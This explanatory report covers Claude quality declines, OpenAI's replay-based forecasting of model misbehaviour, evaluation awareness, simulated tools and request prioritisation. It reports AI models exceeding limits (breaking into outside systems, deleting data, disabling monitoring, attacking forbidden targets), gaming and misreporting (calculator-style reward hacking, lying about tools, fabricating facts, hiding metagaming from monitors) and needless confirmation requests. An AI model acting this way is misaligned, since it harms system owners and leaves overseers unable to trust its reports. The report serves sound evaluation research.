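In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The rules protect people who give Claude confidential code or medical details, but also kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. Reported conversations are an uneven sample, because users are much more likely to notice Thai characters in an English answer than code that is slightly worse than usual.

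Much of the useful information is outside the conversation. A record of the server, chip, software version and active experiments could show that complaints cluster in one place without revealing what anyone wrote. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

OpenAI built such a connection for Codex. After it improved the feedback command, engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found a fault in the software that constrains the format of the model's output. The fault could make Codex change languages mid-answer, and Tibo estimates that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI's headline product measures had not immediately shown a problem.

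Users can study their own logs without these restrictions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing about 235,000 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing straight away. Before Anthropic disclosed the caching fault, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team initially replied that one change Laurenzo had pointed to only hid Claude's thinking from the screen and did not reduce it. InfoQ finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported fit the causes Anthropic later gave, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim. It is also not fully possible to tell from logs like these whether Claude changed or people gave it different work.

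The delay damaged users' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

### Does Anthropic lower quality at busy times?

Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. In its status notice, it made the narrower claim that it never does so intentionally. The difference matters because load can reduce quality by accident. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes change with traffic, so traffic may well have affected how often Claude lost the best token. Anthropic does not say which batch sizes triggered the fault.

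Two of the 2026 changes also reduced computation on purpose. Lower effort meant less thinking, and the caching change was supposed to shorten resumed conversations. Neither depended on how busy the servers were, so both are consistent with Anthropic's statement, but users may not care much about the distinction. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic cared more about its own costs than about delays. Cherny's explanation was that resuming a conversation of 900,000 tokens used a large part of the customer's allowance. Both could be true, since shorter conversations save Anthropic money and use less of the customer's allowance.

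Outsiders can't check the statement directly because they can't see the load. If they ran the same tasks at different hours and found a daily pattern, they still couldn't tell a deliberate reduction from an accidental fault or from slow replies that made an agent run out of time. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing results from the same evaluation at low and high load.

### The remedies and whether they have worked

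After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better debugging tools, and continuous evaluations on the true production system. Under the invented figures used earlier, 10,000 test requests a day would probably reveal the 16% stage of the routing fault within hours. Detecting the 0.8% stage would take about 49 days even if the team knew Claude's normal accuracy exactly, but the fault lasted only 30 days. The tests would also have to go through the public router in many separate sessions, because sticky routing could keep a long session on the right servers.

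In 2026, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This should catch faults that are hidden in internal versions, but it would have only partly helped with the caching fault, because the display change also hid that fault in the public version. Anthropic will also run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. If a change might make Claude less capable, Anthropic will observe it for longer and roll it out gradually.

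A gradual rollout might have helped most with the length limit, an instruction that Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users couldn't separate its effect from the new model's, and an improvement in the model could easily have hidden a 3% loss. If Anthropic had given the instruction to a random half of Opus 4.7 users, it could have compared them with the other half.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer would have found the caching fault. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic chose code it already knew was faulty and does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on good code.

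The published dates do not show that Anthropic became faster at removing harmful changes:

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output (Sonnet 4) | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler fault (Haiku 3.5) | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
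| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Six cases are too few to show a trend, and the lower effort was a deliberate choice rather than an undetected fault. One hint of progress is that Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find the faults there. But those systems may have had no fault to find in 2026. The 2025 remedies focused on the serving system, and the next decline came from the agent software.

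There is little evidence from after April 2026. InfoQ repeats a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the wording Anthropic published, so they may come from other instructions. The user's workaround also addressed five problems at once, so its success is weak evidence about the length limit. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from November 27, concerned failed requests rather than poor answers. Failed requests are much easier to detect, and Anthropic reported a fix six minutes after its first notice.

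Some outsiders now run their own continuous evaluations. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. It uses the ordinary Claude Code program, so it can catch faults in the agent software as well as in the model. But if Claude normally completes 65% of the tasks, the tracker can reliably detect only drops of at least about 19 points from one day's results, or about 7 points from a week's. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 40 days, whereas the length limit was in place for four days.

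Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* gives the clearest sign of a later decline. Claude Code had been completing about 65% of its tasks with Opus 4.7, but after about a week of weaker results the rate was 52%. Brown calls the drop statistically significant, but the 52% seems to be a single day's result, and Brown does not state the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the margin of error could be as much as 14 points either way, and anyone who checks 95 days of results should expect a few unusually bad ones. Brown, who sells access to competing models, does not identify a cause.

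## OpenAI's replay of real conversations with unreleased models

Users complained about both declines in Claude's quality before Anthropic knew what was wrong, and by then the faults had been in the live service for days or weeks. OpenAI has tried to find misbehaviour earlier by running an unreleased model on people's past conversations with its predecessor. It published the method, a form of replay called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

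### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
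4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the model's real traffic and compare.

In their notation, Y is the model now in service, X is the candidate, and r(X → Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations. The forecast is that X will misbehave about as often once it has users of its own:

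r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

The last step makes this method unusual among safety tests. Events after release can show that a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies was wrong, whereas they can't contradict a failure rate measured on deliberately difficult prompts.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described a forerunner of the method, "production evaluations", on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The newer study uses slightly refined versions of their misalignment categories. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

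For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use the later forecasts, which nobody could have fitted to the outcome but which came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

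### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer mostly wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. In nine of the 20 categories, OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts for predicting this, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across these nine categories and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

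Three of the six errors from the hard prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they couldn't show an increase or a decrease, and the researchers counted all three cases as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. Being unable to show a change is a real weakness of the hard prompts, but 13 cases are too few to tell how large the simulation's advantage is.

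The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by that factor. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

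| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

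In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the automated search would have found it before that release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, so a team relying on it would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared when it was about to triple.

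The simulation also had to compete with a much cheaper forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each category with

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that misbehaved. A lower score is better. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beat the assumption of no change overall. Common behaviours influence this average most. The simulation gained a lot from its forecast for lying about tools, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

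Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and a developer can't know before release which categories will be in it. The better argument for the simulation is that it can predict an increase, which a forecast of no change never can. For example, lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that.

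The researchers also report two mistakes of their own. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the simulation look better against the forecast of no change. They also made an error when converting the hard-prompt results into rates. Correcting it weakened the evidence for the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the second result as confirmation.

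### Why the largest errors came from the test pipeline

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had users, then replayed it on its own conversations. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

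The two quantities in the first ratio differ only in the conversations used. Those in the second involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference beyond chance comes from the pipeline, the software that runs the replay.

The pipeline, rather than changes in users' behaviour, caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect pipeline, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the pipeline must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5).

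The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch it has since corrected. Web searches and other tools can also return different results in a replay. The team doesn't identify what suppressed calculator hacking, but a habit of using one tool in an odd way could easily depend on details of how the software offers that tool to the model.

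This is fairly good news for the method, because an engineering fault is easier to fix than a change in what millions of people ask. But there is less sign of improvement than one would hope. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations produced a median error of 1.5 from the pipeline alone. Chance could explain only some of the errors. OpenAI had also changed the pipeline so much that it could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so it did not carry out the fifth step for that release.

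OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. If the pipeline understates a behaviour by the same factor for both models, the factor cancels out of the ratio between them. This method would have improved the earlier harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. Replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave 37.6 cases per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. The replay of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is 3% lower. Lowering GPT-5.2's real rate by the same 3% gives a forecast of 54, much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's eventual rate of 63.4. But the same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, because the pipeline does not always distort both models equally.

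The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are replayed. While a single model was deployed, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes its system prompts during a deployment, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods to even out seasonal changes, but now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

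### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. Replay may also help with this problem, because a real person's question should give a model fewer clues than one written for a test.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using replies from GPT-5.2. One was to give whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and ask whether each was real use or an evaluation. In another, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test.

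The third measure is metagaming, which OpenAI defined in March 2026 as reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows the rules because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, even if it believes the user is real.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
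| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The written tests were easy to spot because many looked like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py. When GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled real traffic as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

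Replay removes the obvious clues, but that doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in a replay as in live use. Everything before the final reply in a replayed conversation came from the live service, so we would expect similar labels even if the last step were unrealistic. The harassment figures come from the same kind of replay, with GPT-5.2 run on its own conversations. The labels nearly matched, but the measured rate was a third lower than in real use.

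An average can also hide suspicion in the rare conversations where it matters most. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives the model a chance to do something seriously harmful, and the model recognises all of these as tests when they are replayed. The share of conversations labelled as evaluations would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the gap between the two figures in the table. A label also shows only what a model can work out when asked. The model may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, or act on it without writing it down.

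A more direct check is to replay a released model on its own conversations and compare its behaviour with the live record, category by category. Williams and colleagues did this to study the pipeline's errors. This comparison is better evidence than matching labels, but it covers only the behaviours that the graders can recognise.

Newer models may also be harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than the replay. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in simulated and real traffic. Even so, Astra showed evaluation awareness in about 5,200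 tasks, far more than the number in which either model did anything seriously wrong.

In that replay, Astra took 34 actions that OpenAI's monitor rated as severe, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Severe actions include deleting data without permission and disabling monitoring. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed that it was aware of being tested, Astra took 57% fewer severe actions than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it had noticed the test, but Astra may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

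### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, which depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving the candidate model access to the live versions would be dangerous because the model could leak secrets or destroy data during the test, and those are the failures developers run the test to find.

A test can reach real systems even when the developer intended to isolate it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.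 In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the Claude incidents, models mistook real systems for part of a test and did damage. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. A developer therefore can't rely on telling a model that nothing is real, or on the model working out for itself what is real.

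For its coding agents, OpenAI has a second language model write the replies that the tools would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4, with the then unreleased GPT-5.5 as the candidate. The simulating model could use four sources:

- the original run, so that a command GPT-5.4 had also used could get the same reply
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
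- a database of real commands and replies from other conversations
- network services that it could read but not change

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real run and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that could not tell the runs apart would be expected to choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

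A simple model makes these numbers easier to interpret. If the judge recognises a share d of the simulated runs and guesses on the rest, it will pick the simulated run as real with probability

w = (1 − d) / 2

By this formula, the judge recognised 77% of the runs without the extra sources and 1% with them. In OpenAI's later tests, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulated run 42% of the time when Sol was also the candidate and 42.6% when Astra was. This implies it recognised about 15% of the simulated runs in each case. The later judge may be better at recognising simulated runs, or the newer candidates may be harder to simulate for.

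The original run helps the simulator most when the new model does roughly what its predecessor did. If the new model finds a password and tries it on another machine, the old run contains no reply to copy, so the simulator has to make one up. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable for new behaviour, which is what the test is supposed to find. An average over thousands of mostly routine tasks would hardly show this weakness.

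The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in cybersecurity exercises in which other language models simulated all the tools. In some runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in them. The institute says it is unclear how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute also notes that models in earlier incidents had called real surroundings simulated before they acted.

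Some evidence suggests that the coding simulations predict real behaviour. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that it would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. OpenAI released Sol anyway because such actions were still rare, and it advised users to supervise the model's coding work.

### What one replayed reply leaves out

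The method replays a single turn, so it can't show how users would respond to the candidate model. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. This may be true of most categories, but some harms build up over a long exchange. Emotional reliance is a likely example. Its real rate for GPT-5.4 was three times the forecast, although the study doesn't show that replaying only one turn caused the error.

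This limit is more serious for long-running agents, because each step of a harmful plan may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused internal use of one such model after incidents with it. The company now argues that an evaluation should reflect how long the model works in real use, and it builds some tests from failures it has seen.

The sample also includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API requests and any conversation with an attached file. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. If the excluded conversations were a fifth of the total and a misbehaviour was five times as common in them, the overall rate would be 18 per 100,000 even if a forecast of 10 per 100,000 was correct for the sample. OpenAI can't simply add these conversations to the test, because many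 of the users have chosen not to share them.

Removing personal details from the remaining conversations can distort the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says this may have led the grader to wrongly mark the models as fabricating facts. The fifth step won't reliably reveal such errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the figure that OpenAI checks it against. For example, if a grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could still look perfect.

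Stored conversations also can't show how people will change their requests after a release. The four models in the study were fairly similar reasoning models released within seven months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

### When the reasoning stops being readable

To identify several kinds of dishonesty, the grader needs the model's written reasoning. It can call a false statement a fabrication only if that reasoning shows that the model knew the statement was false. Otherwise the statement looks like an honest mistake.

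OpenAI's research on metagaming shows why this evidence may not last. In one test, a model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. The share of runs with visible metagaming fell from 54.9% late in the model's training on difficult tasks to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI could not say whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down.

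The same problem affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and the monitor that counted the severe actions relied on that reasoning. Part of the 53% fall could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also behaved much better in tests based mainly on its actions. In one of these, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

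### Failures too rare to appear

The chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one failure, if failures are independent and occur at rate p, is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. A 95% chance would take about 30 million replays. A failure this rare still matters for a service of ChatGPT's size, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

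OpenAI says that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one, because somebody has to notice the pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000, because a behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The calculation is sound, but the assumption that the search would find every such pattern is based mostly on one success, with calculator hacking.

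OpenAI has tested whether the monitor for its coding agents can catch kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. It took real cases that the monitor had rated as severe (level 3 out of 4), removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Staff mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so an unfamiliar kind of serious misbehaviour could be recorded without anyone looking at it. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was adding further checks to bring unusual lower-rated cases to people's attention.

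More computing power helps with rare failures only up to a point, and replays use chips that could otherwise serve users, though they can run when demand is low. Choosing the conversations deliberately may work better. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a filter can pick out the 1% of conversations that contain 90% of these failures. A million replays from that 1% would contain about nine failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a random million. The team would then multiply the measured rate by 0.01 to estimate how much those conversations contribute to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could select conversations this way, but the filter has to correctly identify where failures are likely. They still recommend adversarial testing for failures that nobody has imagined or that only a new tool makes possible.

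### Audits with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

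Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but too low to settle a close comparison.

That is still surprisingly good for data two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that WildChat would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the models in the original conversations never did it. Replaying old conversations can reveal a new model's behaviour as long as they contain ordinary requests that could prompt it, such as a request to do a sum.

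WildChat is much weaker for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims of finished work. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, so a few extreme cases may explain the discrepancy.

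Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. An auditor can judge harassment from the reply alone but usually needs the reasoning to detect concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented high-stakes scenarios. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.97).

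This agreement might mean that ordinary chats show how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that Petri's overall scores may also depend largely on common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, produced nearly the same ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Since the prompts are public, an auditor could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

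## Which requests go first when capacity runs short

Replays of stored conversations can wait until chips are idle, but a safety check on an answer that a user is waiting for cannot. A team that runs both on the chips that serve its users needs a rule for which requests to delay or refuse when capacity runs short. Web companies developed such rules long before they served language models.

### Refusing the least important requests first

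Google gives every request between its own servers one of four levels of importance. *Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines them as follows.

| Level | What Google expects |
| --- | --- |
| CRITICAL_PLUS | A failure would seriously affect users |
| CRITICAL | A failure would affect users, perhaps less severely; the default for live services |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Some requests will fail at times; the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later |
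| SHEDDABLE | Some requests will often fail, and occasionally all of them will |

An overloaded server refuses requests at the lower levels first. Each service should have enough capacity for all the traffic it expects at the top two levels. A request's level also applies to any further requests it causes.

A request's importance is separate from its urgency. Search suggestions have to appear while the user is typing, but Google can drop them without much harm. An evaluation that decides whether to release a model is important even if it can wait until night.

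Refusing requests also takes work, and a server can become overloaded by doing little else. Google therefore makes the client (the program sending the requests) hold some back. The client counts how many requests it tried to make over the past two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then refuses each new request itself with probability

P = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

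Suppose the client tried 1,000 requests, the server accepted 400, and K is 2. P is then 200/1,001, or about 20%. The client will send about 800 of its next 1,000 requests, and if the server again accepts 400, it will refuse the other 400. With K = 1.1, P rises to 56%, so the client sends about 440 and the server refuses only 40. Google usually prefers K = 2 because the extra attempts help clients notice sooner when the server's capacity changes. Google keeps separate counts for each level, so many refused test requests don't make a client hold back its users' requests.

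A testing program that immediately repeats every refused request can make an overload much worse. Even with a limit of three attempts per request, traffic can nearly triple. Google also limits retries to 10% of a client's requests, which keeps the increase to about 10%.

### Netflix's test of its priorities

*Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix applies the idea to the service that starts playback. Some requests come from people pressing play. Others are prefetches, which a device sends while someone is browsing so that a film will start faster if they choose it. Losing a prefetch delays the start of playback slightly at most, but Netflix's earlier software refused both kinds of request equally when it was overloaded.

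A few months after Netflix started prioritizing requests, prefetches from Android devices rose to 12 times their usual rate following an outage, probably because the devices had been storing them up. At one point Netflix refused more than half of all requests. The success rate for prefetches fell to 20% at the worst moment, but more than 99.4% of requests from people pressing play succeeded. This was a single incident with no control group, but in an earlier test with artificial delays, the old software refused both kinds of request while the new software refused only prefetches.

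Priorities help less when most of the traffic is important. The 2025 talk *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, by Mendiratta and Fedorka, describes a surge of critical requests during a live event. Netflix took capacity from less important traffic but still couldn't serve all the critical requests.

The labels can also be wrong. Netflix found that some requests marked as important had adequate fallbacks, while others were critical though nobody had intended them to be. It now checks the labels by making requests fail on purpose. If a supposedly unimportant request fails and fewer people can play their films, the label is wrong. Netflix also tests its live services with artificial surges of traffic. It runs at most one of these tests per region at a time, and stops every running test if customers are affected, even when it can't tell why.

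An AI company that ranked its evaluations this way would probably put nearly all of them last. Users don't notice when an evaluation stops running, and the harm appears only later, if the company releases a bad model that the evaluation would have caught.

### Running deferrable work in the gaps

Demand for language models rises and falls quickly. Sun, Wang and Lai (2025) found in *HyGen* that requests to Microsoft's service could vary threefold within minutes. Companies buy enough chips for the peaks, so many are idle at other times. Several recent systems use the idle chips for work that can wait, such as summarising documents or running benchmarks.

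HyGen puts urgent and deferrable requests in the same batch. It predicts how long the next step will take and adds deferrable requests only while the predicted delay stays within a limit the operator sets. In tests with small models, it processed up to 3.87 times as much total work as a system serving only urgent requests. The gain shrinks as urgent traffic approaches the server's capacity.

*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent runs on about 8,000 chips. The system keeps two models on the same chip and pauses the deferrable one within a millisecond of an urgent request arriving. It doesn't resume the deferrable model in the short gaps between tokens, so each urgent request causes at most one interruption. Deferrable work used an extra 34.6% of chip time on average and replaced about 2,170 dedicated chips. Urgent requests waited less than 5% longer for their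 first token and less than 2% longer for each later one. The delay figures come from replaying ten pairs of workloads on a test cluster, so they may not reflect everything that happens in production.

Ant Group's system, described in *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lends out whole chips instead. It moves an idle model's weights into the server's ordinary memory and gives its chips to another model. A week of records from 1,100 chips suggests that the company could lend out at most about 38% of their time. This estimate assumes that there is always deferrable work to run, that all copies of a service are idle together, and that the original model can return within seconds. If it took four minutes, as a normal start does, less than 8% would be available. In a four-hour trial on eight chips, the median urgent request got its first token in under 0.2 seconds, but the slowest 1% waited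 at least ten seconds.

Interruptions can distort an evaluation that runs in these gaps. In Shi and colleagues' records, half of the gaps lasted about a minute or less, although most of the available time came from gaps longer than an hour. If the system discards an interrupted reply and starts again, a long reply may never finish. An evaluation that stops at a deadline would then leave out mostly long replies and long agent tasks, where some kinds of misbehaviour are most likely. Pausing and resuming replies avoids this, and in the trial it also produced 22% more deferrable output. The tester still has to stop an agent's timer during a pause, or the agent will run out of time because the service was busy.

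### The tiers that providers sell

Outside customers can buy different levels of priority. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) surveys the options, which range from exclusive use of chips to cheap batch processing. The prices below are relative to the standard tier and come from Google's *Priority inference*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's *Batch processing* and *Service tiers*.

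| Provider | Urgent tier | Interruptible tier | Batch tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 75–100% more | Half price; aims to reply in 1–15 minutes | Half price; up to 24 hours |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Double | Half price | Half price |
| Anthropic | Only for organisations with an existing capacity commitment | Not among its three tiers | Half price |

All three companies suggest their cheaper tiers for evaluations. OpenAI's *Flex processing* lists "model evaluations" first among its examples of lower-priority work, and Google's *Flex inference* mentions regression tests graded by a language model. These tiers suit tests whose results don't depend on when they run. But OpenAI may refuse Flex requests when resources are short, and Google may drop them when standard traffic rises, so Flex results are a poor measure of what users get at busy times.

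A tester also needs to record which tier handled each request, because one set of results can mix two kinds of service. OpenAI suggests retrying a refused request at the standard tier if the customer needs an answer. It may also handle excess urgent requests as standard ones if a customer's urgent traffic grows too quickly, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. Google's replies include a label showing the tier that served them.

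These tiers show how the companies rank customers' requests, and they may rank their own evaluations quite differently.

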